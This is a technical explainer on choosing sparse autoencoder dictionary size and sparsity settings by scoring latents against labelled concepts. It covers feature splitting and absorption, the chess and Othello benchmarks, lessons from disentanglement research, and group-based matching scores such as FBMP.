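# Choosing sparse autoencoder hyperparameters with labelled concept dictionaries

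## What is set when a sparse autoencoder is trained, and why the training loss does not choose it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the intermediate values computed by a larger one. It expresses those values as a sum of a few components chosen from a long list. Researchers hope that each component will correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or the edge of a tumour. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks do what they do. Training finds the components without labels.

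Whoever trains an SAE must first choose how many components it has and how many can be active at once. These choices change which components it learns, and the training loss cannot settle them. Some researchers therefore use concepts that people have already labelled on the inputs, and keep the settings whose components match those concepts best. Concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts first and then the class from those concepts, need such labels anyway.

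### From activations to latents

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers often use for tests, the vector passed from layer to layer has 768 entries for each token (a word or piece of a word). The entries of such vectors usually can't be interpreted on their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's activations, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text in a small language model.

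One explanation is superposition. A feature, a property the network represents, may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to a single entry of the activation vector. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network has more features than that, some directions must overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that a network can still work this way because the interference is rare and small if each feature is rarely present. Rarity also makes it possible to undo the mixing, because although infinitely many combinations of thousands of overlapping directions can add up to the same 768 numbers, far fewer use only a handful of directions.

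An SAE looks for such a handful. Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries and $n$ for the number of hidden units, or latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from the activations, forms one weighted sum per latent, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). The outcome $z$ holds one activation per latent, most of them zero. The second equation is the decoder: it multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results up to give $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

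$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second, called the sparsity term or L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the trainer picks. Without this penalty, an SAE with enough latents could copy its input. Trainers also hold the latent directions at length one, because otherwise longer directions would allow smaller activations and so reduce the penalty.

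### Three numbers, and the designs that control one of them

Dictionary size is the number of latents, $n$. The expansion factor is $n/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the activations. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. An SAE with 3,072 latents on 768-dimensional activations has an expansion factor of 4. If L0 is 32, the average latent fires on one input in 96. Doubling the dictionary to 6,144 latents (factor 8) with L0 still at 32 means the average latent fires on one input in 192. So at the same L0, latents in a larger dictionary fire on fewer inputs on average. The same expansion factor gives different dictionary sizes on networks with different activation dimensions. For example, a factor of 4 on 2,048-dimensional activations gives 8,192 latents.

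The trainer sets the dictionary size directly, but whether they also set L0 directly depends on the design. An L1 penalty only influences L0, so a trainer who wants 32 active latents has to try values of $\lambda$ until the average is near 32. The penalty also grows with the size of each activation, which biases all of them downwards. Gao and colleagues replace it with TopK, which keeps the K largest values on each input and zeroes the rest. L0 is then K, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

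TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complex inputs. BatchTopK, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) introduces, applies the limit across a batch, so inputs use K latents on average but each can use more or fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which it outputs zero, and penalises the number of active latents. This penalty has a coefficient, so L0 again has to be tuned by trial. Matryoshka SAEs keep the BatchTopK rule for L0 but train nested blocks of latents, from a first block up to the full dictionary, so that each block can reconstruct the input on its own.

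An SAE can use fewer latents than its dictionary size suggests, because many latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in this sense when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

### What a larger dictionary does to a concept

In a small SAE, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, they found three latents instead, for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64-encoded plain text. This division of one concept among several narrower latents is called feature splitting. Whether it is an improvement depends on which concepts the user wants to find.

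Extra latents also capture information that a small dictionary misses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests this on GPT-2 Small by inserting latents from a dictionary of 1,536, one at a time, into a dictionary of 768. Latents whose directions were unlike any already present (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while latents close to an existing one tended to increase it because the combined dictionary then reconstructed the same information twice. The larger dictionary had therefore added some new information and divided some existing information more finely, but dictionary size alone does not show the proportions.

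Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose one latent fires on words that begin with S and another on the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but if the "snake" latent's direction already includes the "begins with S" component, the general latent can stay inactive and the SAE uses one fewer active latent. The general latent then looks like a detector for initial S that misses some words for no apparent reason. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes these misses as systematic, occurring wherever a more specific latent can fire instead.

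Absorption is one case where the training loss conflicts with what the user wants. Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the Matryoshka design cut a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but explained two percentage points less of the variance in the activations. Anyone choosing by reconstruction would therefore have picked the dictionary with more absorption.

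### Why the loss cannot set size or sparsity

Reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows, so using it to choose a size means choosing the largest one that the budget allows. Gao and colleagues measured how it falls. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations they fitted

$$L(n,K) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_K \ln K + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln K \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln K},$$

where $L$ is the error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. With their fitted constants and K = 32, each doubling of $n$ removes about a tenth of the first term. The second term, which no increase in size can reduce, stands at about 0.2 and shrinks only if K rises. Nowhere does the curve turn upwards to mark a dictionary as too large. Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing errors across sizes is not a fair comparison, since more latents make the task easier.

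Raising K also lowers the error, and the task becomes trivial as K approaches the number of dimensions. With an L1 penalty, the trainer cannot compare total losses across values of $\lambda$, because changing $\lambda$ changes the loss itself, and the lowest loss is always at $\lambda = 0$. Choosing the best error at the smallest L0 also fails at the extreme. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could assign a latent to every possible activation vector. We would learn nothing from such an SAE, even though it would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent.

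A milder form of the same problem can arise at ordinary sizes. Some features seem to lie on curves rather than along single directions. In some language models, for example, the days of the week form a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that extra latents could slightly lower the loss, with each latent covering a shorter arc. In a large dictionary, the loss might therefore keep falling as more latents go to one common curved feature and none to rarer features.

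### Red squares

The difficulty remains even when the size and the sparsity penalty are fixed. Suppose every input is a red or blue square or circle, and the network represents these four properties as perpendicular directions of length one. The activation vector for a red square is then the "red" direction plus the "square" direction. Two different dictionaries, each with four latents, can reconstruct every activation vector without error.

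| | Simple latents | Composite latents |
|---|---|---|
| The four latents | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Active on each input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity term | 2λ | √2 λ, about 1.41λ |

The simple dictionary uses two latents, each with activation 1. The composite dictionary uses a single latent pointing diagonally between "red" and "square", with activation √2, the length of the diagonal. The composite dictionary has a lower total loss for any positive λ, so training that reaches the minimum will not return the simple latents.

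TopK does no better. At K = 1 the composites still rebuild everything, while the simple dictionary can express "red" or "square" but not both, and loses half of the squared length of every vector. At K = 2 both dictionaries have zero error and the loss is tied. The trainer's choice of K, made before training, has decided whether the simple latents stand a chance. (There is a general proof that too low an L0 rewards wrong latents.)

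Dictionary size matters once there are more colours and shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six simple latents or nine composites, and ten of each need twenty or a hundred. Only a large dictionary has room for the composites, which is why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* predicts that larger SAEs will tend to learn them.

More varied data does not necessarily break the tie. If the data also includes inputs that are red with no shape, blue with no shape, and so on, the four composites can no longer reconstruct everything. But an SAE with eight latents can hold both the composites and the single concepts, using "red" for bare red and "red square" for red squares. It then reconstructs every input without error, using one active latent each time. The loss therefore rewards a dictionary whose "red" latent is inactive on every red square, which is absorption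 again.

Results from small trained models largely match the arithmetic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, describes SAEs trained on a toy network whose inputs combined one of two features with one of two others. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations across a grid of learning rates and λ values. A few runs found single features, but other runs reached a lower loss with the combinations. The evidence for real language models is less direct. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes training a second SAE on the latent directions of a first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

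Commenters on the LessWrong post objected that this may not be a failure. The post treated the single features as the true ones, but the SAE was trained only on activation vectors, and the same vectors could have been generated from the combinations. The objection seems right, and it is a further problem for using the loss to choose between the two sets of latents. If the network later uses colour and shape separately, the simple latents describe it better, but the activations at that layer don't show how later layers use them.

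Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different versions of it fit the data equally well, however much data there is. In the example of the four coloured shapes, both accounts of what the network represents give the same activations, and only the sparsity term separates them, by favouring the more economical one. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as hidden causes of the activations. It shows that two different sets of causes can produce exactly the same distribution of activations while disagreeing about which concept was present on a given input. The paper argues that a method needs explicit assumptions about the concepts to guarantee a unique answer. It also cites findings that the same SAE, trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, can extract very different concepts.

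### How people choose without labels

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent some time looking for an equivalent of test loss, the usual measure of a machine-learning model, but had found nothing satisfactory. They trained SAEs with expansion factors from 1 to 256 on a layer of 512 neurons and did most of their detailed analysis at factor 8. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls the choice of dictionary size subjective and advises trying several sizes on the task at hand. In practice, researchers in two 2026 studies arrived at very different factors.

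In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) study diffusion models, which generate images from text. They train TopK SAEs on gradients rather than activations. Each gradient is a 2,048-entry vector that shows how to change the representation of a word in the prompt to move one generated image towards another. To choose the expansion factor, they held K at 32, trained six SAEs on gradients for the word "monster", and counted the latents that fired at least once.

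| Expansion factor | Dictionary size | Latents that fired | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 4 | 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 8 | 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 16 | 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 32 | 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

Skierś and colleagues chose factor 1 because most of the added capacity went unused. This is a fair judgement about efficiency but weak evidence about how many directions there are to find. Each doubling of the dictionary still added between 41% and 49% more working latents, with no sign of levelling off, and the count does not distinguish new directions from split ones. The low shares of working latents may also be partly due to the training recipe, since Gao and colleagues greatly reduced the number of dead latents by changing theirs. The test word, "monster", also favoured a small dictionary, because it used the fewest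 latents (1,425 in that count) of the five concepts for which Skierś and colleagues report figures at factor 1. "Car" used 1,880 of the 2,048, which left little room for more.

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with K = 32 on activations from networks that outline tumours and anatomical structures in brain scans. They compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 on reconstruction error, explained variance, the share of dead latents and how interpretable the latents were, and chose 16. Factor 8 gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, and factor 32 left many more latents dead and broke concepts into fragments.

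No formula combines these considerations, so another team could prefer 8 or 32 based on the same results. The paper gives mixed assessments of splitting. Its main text says larger dictionaries have cleaner latents that are more specific to one concept, but its appendix counts excessive fragmentation against them. Neither study reports trying any K other than 32 when choosing its dictionary size, although the red-square case shows that K can determine which latents a dictionary of a given size contains.

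## Kinds of labelled concept dictionary and the argument for choosing by them

Ahmed and colleagues relied partly on judgement, whereas a labelled concept dictionary gives every team the same fixed list of concepts and the same way of counting how many of them an SAE has found. Researchers use terms like this for three different things: labels that people attach to inputs, directions in activation space that a classifier has learned from such labels, and features that a researcher has built into artificial data.

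### What each kind can certify

CUB is a collection of bird photographs in which annotators recorded which of 312 attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, they saw in each picture. COCO labels the objects in everyday photographs. For language models, researchers use probing datasets, which are texts sorted by some property such as topic or sentiment. These labels describe what is in the input, such as a bird with red wings, but don't show whether the network represents it. If no latent fires on red wings, the SAE may have missed the concept, or the network may never have represented it.

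A supervised direction, such as a linear probe, helps to separate these two explanations. To make a linear probe for red wings, a researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the probe is accurate on new photographs, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover, so the problem is more likely to be in the SAE. But an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe may also rely on something that often appears with red wings in the photographs.

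Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) supply directions of the same sort. From an activation vector $a$, a typical CBM computes

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(W_c\,a + b_c), \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_y\,\hat{c} + b_y).$$

The first equation gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and each row of $W_c$ is the direction for one concept. The second equation predicts the class from the concept scores alone, so a bird classifier would first predict red wings and a hooked bill, and then the species. Training penalises errors on both the concepts and the class.

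Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose these directions as a partial reference for SAEs, but not as ground truth, because the concepts reflect human choices and the limits of annotation. They expect a good SAE to recover each of the CBM's concepts from a few latents and to find many other concepts. But some CBMs would make a poor reference. They list variants that use no concept labels and take their directions from a language model's suggestions or from the latents of an SAE. Judging SAEs against directions taken from an SAE would be circular.

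With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the feature directions and which features are present on each input, then sums the directions of those features to make activation vectors. The red and blue shapes of the previous section were a small example, and the benchmark SynthSAEBench is a larger one. Every feature is known, including ones that no annotator would think of, so a missing feature is certainly the SAE's failure. But the results are difficult to carry over to real networks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, warn that toy models may leave out crucial aspects of real language models.

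### Names in a sentence

Makelov and colleagues instead built supervised directions for a real model and tested whether those directions controlled its behaviour. They used the indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the repeated name), and which of the two comes first. The dataset had 216 names and three sentence templates, one of which appeared only in testing. GPT-2 Small gave the right name about 91% of the time.

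Earlier work had identified 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as the circuit that performs this task. For each of them, Makelov and colleagues collected activations on 20,000 sentences and computed one vector per attribute value. The vector for "indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximated each activation as

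$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average. With enough data, the vectors for an attribute shrink to zero exactly when no linear classifier can read that attribute any better than by guessing. These averages therefore contain the same kind of evidence as a probe.

The approximation also lets a researcher edit an attribute, for example changing the indirect object from Mary to Anna by subtracting the Mary vector and adding the Anna vector. Makelov and colleagues compared GPT-2's output after such edits with its output when they swapped in activations from a sentence that had the new name. The outputs agreed in more than 80% of cases at every group of heads tested. The agreement means little for the subject's name, because GPT-2 often gave the same answer without any edit. For the other attributes, it is good evidence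 that the vectors capture something the network uses, which neither labels nor an accurate probe could establish.

The choice of attributes mattered. A list of the first, second and third names describes the sentences as fully as the original list does, but vectors for those attributes approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Another list, which paired each name with its position, gave almost the same reconstructions as the original. This kind of test can therefore eliminate a bad list but cannot identify a single correct one.

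The SAEs did less well by this standard. Those trained on the task sentences had 1,024 latents for 64-dimensional activations. Makelov and colleagues could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object by changing up to six of these latents. With SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These web-text SAEs did about as well as task SAEs whose latent directions had stayed at their random starting values, so their learned directions gave no visible advantage in editing. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned the SAEs exhaustively, and they hoped that others would use such tests for tuning.

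Makelov and colleagues ran one wide sweep, on a head whose activations carry both the subject's and the indirect object's names. They tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents and sparsity coefficients across two orders of magnitude, with 100,000 training sentences. Many settings produced a recognisable latent for almost every indirect object, but no setting produced more than 22 for the subjects. The network does represent the subject there, and removing it changes the output about as much as removing the indirect object. The only obvious difference was that the subject vectors were slightly shorter. When they shrank the indirect-object vectors inside the activations, the SAEs learned recognisable latents for more subjects.

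This result supports the use of labels, because reconstruction error alone would not have shown that every setting was missing the same concept. But it also shows that the scores depend heavily on which concepts are on the list. If the list had contained only indirect objects, many of the same SAEs would have scored nearly perfectly.

### Pieces on a board

Games provide a much longer list of exact labels with very little effort, since a program can work out the position from the moves. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello, which are given only lists of moves and trained to predict the next one. Both have eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the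 time. The Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

Chess had 768 concepts, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3". Othello had 128, one for each of the two disc colours on each square. A separate chess list contained strategic properties such as check, pins and forks. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, using four training methods, expansion factors of 8 and 16, and a range of sparsity penalties.

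They computed two scores. The matching score finds the latent that best detects each concept and averages these latents' detection scores, where 1 is perfect detection. (Karvonen and colleagues call it coverage, a name that Rocchi and colleagues use for something else.) The board score measures how well someone could rebuild the position from the latents. They used 1,000 games to find latents that correctly indicate a piece at least 95% of the times they fire, then reconstructed positions in another 1,000 games from those latents alone. The best results were as follows.

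| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Matching score, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board score, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board score, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probes are almost perfect, so the activations contain the information and the SAEs fail to capture some of it. The board score is much higher than the matching score because many latents are composites, like the "red square" latent. For example, a latent might detect a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Both pieces are present whenever it fires, but it misses most positions that have only one of them.

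SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, which were sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. But the SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both label-based scores.

Even with exact labels, a concept can be a poor test of an SAE if it is too easy to predict. An SAE trained on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a board score of 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues ignored pieces on their starting squares. Its score rose to 0.52 when they counted those pieces, because much of an early position can be predicted from the move number. Some strategic concepts have the same weakness. The best latent for whether the player still has a queen scored 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one. The scores for whether the player is in check were 1.00 and 0.13, so only this second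 concept reveals much about what the SAE found in the trained network.

Lessons about sparsity may not transfer from games to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello model are far denser than those for language models, and that more latents fire as the position becomes more complex. In some late layers, L0 approached 128, the full number of dimensions. A K that suits such a model would be a poor starting point for web text.

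### An earlier attempt to choose models by labels

Disentanglement researchers faced the same choice several years earlier. They wanted networks that describe an image with a few numbers, each controlling a single factor such as colour, size or position. Their usual tool, the variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. It learns without labels, and its users have to set the strength of a penalty meant to keep the factors separate.

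Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can identify the right factors from images alone. Suppose two independent factors each follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors, each a mixture of the old ones, with exactly the same joint distribution. A generator that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from the new factors, so a method given only images cannot determine which pair is real. The theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed this thoroughly without changing its joint distribution.

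Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether real data has enough structure to make this harmless. They covered six methods, six penalty strengths and seven image datasets, with 50 random starts for each combination. The penalty strength and the random start seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to identify good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

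Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested whether a small number of labels is enough to choose between models. They trained another 23,040 models without labels, scored each on either 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and compared the rankings with scores from a test set of 10,000. With two of the three scores they tried, 100 labelled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, were enough to identify good models and settings. Grouping the labels into at most five coarse values did no apparent harm, and making 10% of them random did only slight harm.

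In a test that is particularly relevant to SAEs, they labelled only two randomly chosen factors. The rankings still agreed well with test scores for all the factors, though less well than when the labels were imperfect in other ways. This suggests that models which separate some factors tend to separate the others too. But these datasets have only a handful of factors, so the two labelled ones were a large share of the total, and they also contributed to the test score. A list of bird attributes, by contrast, may cover only a tiny part of what a vision network represents.

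Locatello and colleagues also tried using the labels in training. With 100 exact labels, this did better in 70.5% of comparisons than using the labels only to choose among models. When the labels covered just two factors, each approach won half the time. Lists for SAEs are nearly always partial too, so the result gives some support to using the labels only for the choice.

### The argument in five premises

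These studies suggest a general argument for choosing SAE settings by labelled concepts. It has five premises:

1. The training loss leaves the choice of dictionary size and sparsity open.
2. The network represents the labelled concepts, in a form that latents can capture.
3. A score computed from the labels compares different settings fairly.
4. Differences in score between settings are larger than the noise.
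5. Settings that recover the labelled concepts well also recover unlabelled concepts well.

If all five hold, the setting with the best score is the one to use.

The first premise is well supported. Besides the red squares, Rocchi and colleagues cite findings that small changes in size, sparsity or training schedule produce very different latents with similar reconstruction error. Makelov and colleagues add a case where the wrong answer has the lower loss. Their SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two values, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. To see why, they made artificial activations from two round clusters. An SAE with enough randomly chosen latents had a lower total loss than one with a single latent for each cluster, for any sparsity coefficient and even with unlimited data.

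Scores differ in how fairly they compare dictionaries and in how noisy they are. A dictionary of 8,192 latents has twice as many chances to match a concept by luck as one of 4,096, and the disentanglement results show how much the random start can affect a score.

The main reason to use an SAE is to find concepts that nobody has labelled, so the argument for tuning it by labels needs premise 5. Someone who wants only the labelled concepts could drop the premise, but would then have little reason to train an SAE, since in the chess model probes scored 0.98 while the best SAE's matching score was 0.48.

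### Concepts that don't fit a latent

Premise 2 is that the network represents the concept and that the representation has a suitable shape. For the board games, the first part has strong support. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

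Even for board games, the wording of the labels matters. Early work on the Othello model needed a nonlinear probe to read the discs because it labelled them as black or white. Later researchers found that the model represents them as "mine" or "yours", which a linear probe can read. In chess too, linear probes worked for a piece's owner but not for its colour. Both descriptions give the same information if you know whose turn it is, but an SAE scored on colour across all moves would have looked much worse than it was. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move.

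It is less clear that the chess network represents strategic concepts. Linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 properties that Karvonen and colleagues tested, including 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks. The best latents scored 0.33 and 0.38 on those two. The network may represent pins nonlinearly or not at all, and in either case a low score is weak evidence against the SAE.

The claim about shape is harder to check. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design can detect only concepts with certain shapes, because its encoder limits the region of activation space in which a latent can fire.

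| Design | Where a latent fires | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary; may differ in number of dimensions |
| TopK | In a group of pyramid-shaped regions | Separable by angle; all with the same number of dimensions |

A flat boundary can be a problem when a concept covers only the middle of a range. Suppose a network records the size of an object as a distance along one direction: 1 for small, 2 for medium and 3 for large. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. One latent can pick out the large objects, and another, pointing the opposite way, can pick out the small ones. No latent can pick out the medium objects alone, because their weighted sum always lies halfway between those of the small and large objects. TopK does not help if the SAE's offset is zero, since all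 three sizes then lie at the same angle.

The number of dimensions a concept needs also matters. Some concepts, such as whether a statement is true, seem to need only one direction. Others need several, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can use more latents for concepts that need several dimensions, but a TopK SAE cannot, because its K is fixed. BatchTopK can, though Hindupur and colleagues analyse only the three designs in the table.

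The days of the week also show how labels can influence the choice of K. Suppose the seven days lie evenly round a circle of radius one, with Monday at the far right. At K = 1, a dictionary with seven latents, one pointing at each day, rebuilds every day perfectly. At K = 2, four latents pointing right, up, left and down are enough, because any point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of them. If we count a latent as on whenever it is above zero, each of the four is on for three or four days, and the best detector for any one day also fires on two others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, is 0.5, compared with 1 for each of the seven latents.

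Both dictionaries have zero error, and labels for individual days would favour K = 1. Whether that is the better description depends on how the network uses the circle. If the network computes "two days later" by rotating the whole plane, seven separate latents obscure the structure it uses, so choosing by these labels would give the worse description.

Hindupur and colleagues tested their argument on artificial data and on activations from real models. They report that existing designs missed concepts whose shapes did not suit them, and that their new design, SpaDE, recovered concepts the others had missed. They also acknowledge that nobody has a complete account of how networks arrange concepts, so it is unclear how many entries on a list like CUB's have shapes that do not suit existing designs.

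Comparing different designs is especially risky, because the winner may just suit the shapes of the concepts that happen to be on the list. The names in Makelov and colleagues' sentences and the pieces on a chessboard are all either present or absent, so a design could do well on them but badly on concepts that vary by degree. Comparing sizes or sparsity levels within one design is safer, but it carries some of the same risk, as the days of the week show. A researcher can run linear probes first and remove any concept that they cannot detect. This avoids penalising the SAE for information that may be missing from the network, but it also means the SAE is tuned to the concepts that are easiest to detect.

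## Scores that match latents to labels

The matching score for the chess and Othello models used the single best latent for each concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) define a version for images and extend it to small groups of latents. They also use edited photographs to test whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself or to something that usually appears with it.

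### One latent per concept

The score treats each latent as either on or off. A latent counts as on for an image if its activation is above zero, however weak. Its precision $P$ for a concept is the share of the images where it is on that really show the concept. Its recall $R$ is the share of the images showing the concept where it is on. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

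One-to-one matching computes the F1 score of every latent on each concept, keeps the highest score for each concept, and averages these scores over all concepts. The same latent can be the best match for several concepts.

Suppose we have ten images, and the concept is present in images 1 to 6. The SAE has three latents. (The last column is a variant of F1 that the next part explains.)

| Latent | Fires on images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
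|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 to 9 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

One-to-one matching pairs the concept with C, for a score of 0.80, although C also fires on three of the four images without the concept. Together, A and B fire on five of the six images with the concept and on none of the others. Feature splitting produces latents like A and B, and a score that allows only one latent per concept will undervalue them.

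### Groups of latents

Klotz and colleagues therefore let several latents represent one concept. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), builds a group for each concept as follows:

1. Start with an empty group, and treat all the images labelled with the concept as uncovered.
2. Pick the latent whose firing is most similar to the uncovered labels.
3. Join it to the group by OR, so that the group is on wherever at least one of its latents is on.
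4. Remove the images on which the new latent fires from the uncovered set.
5. Compute the F1 of the group against the full original labels. If it has not risen, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size, $k$.

The matching score is the F1 of the final group, averaged over concepts. For the similarity in step 2, Klotz and colleagues use

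$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is F1. Values below 1 give more weight to precision.

If we select by F1 in the example, we pick C first. It covers all six labelled images, so adding A or B to the group would change nothing. The procedure stops with C alone and a score of 0.80.

If we select by F0.5, we pick A first, with a score of 0.83. The group's F1 is then 0.67, and images 4, 5 and 6 are still uncovered. Measured against those three, B scores 0.91 and C only 0.38, because six of C's nine firings now count as errors. Adding B makes the group fire on images 1 to 5 and raises its F1 to 0.91. Only C fires on image 6, but adding it would bring in three false alarms and lower the group's F1 to 0.80, so the procedure leaves C out and stops with A and B.

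Precision matters more than recall here because OR can only add images, so a later latent can recover an image that an earlier one missed but can't remove a false positive. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern with the 312 bird attributes in CUB. Selecting latents by F1 gave a high score after the first latent, but the score then stalled. Smaller values of $\beta$ needed more latents but tended to reach a higher final score. They chose $\beta = 0.5$ as a compromise and allowed at most three latents per group because scores levelled off beyond that. When they raised the limit to 20 for one TopK SAE, half of the attributes still used five latents or fewer. They suspect that the SAE had not properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

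Taking the $k$ latents with the highest individual F1 works less well, because the best few often fire on the same images. In the example, the top two are C and A, and A adds nothing to C. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents trained on COCO, groups of ten chosen this way scored 0.16, compared with 0.40 for FBMP. Both scores are corrected for dictionary size, as explained below.

Allowing groups also changes which dictionaries score well. In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, suppose the four kinds of input are equally common and the label is "red". The simple dictionary has a "red" latent and scores 1. In the composite dictionary, the best single latent is "red square" or "red circle", with an F1 of 0.67. But FBMP joins these two latents and gives the composite dictionary a score of 1, so FBMP doesn't distinguish between the dictionaries. With ten shapes instead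 of two, three composites would cover only three tenths of the red inputs, for an F1 of 0.46. The limit $k$ therefore determines how much a concept can be split before the score drops, and anyone choosing a dictionary size to avoid splitting should also look at the one-to-one score.

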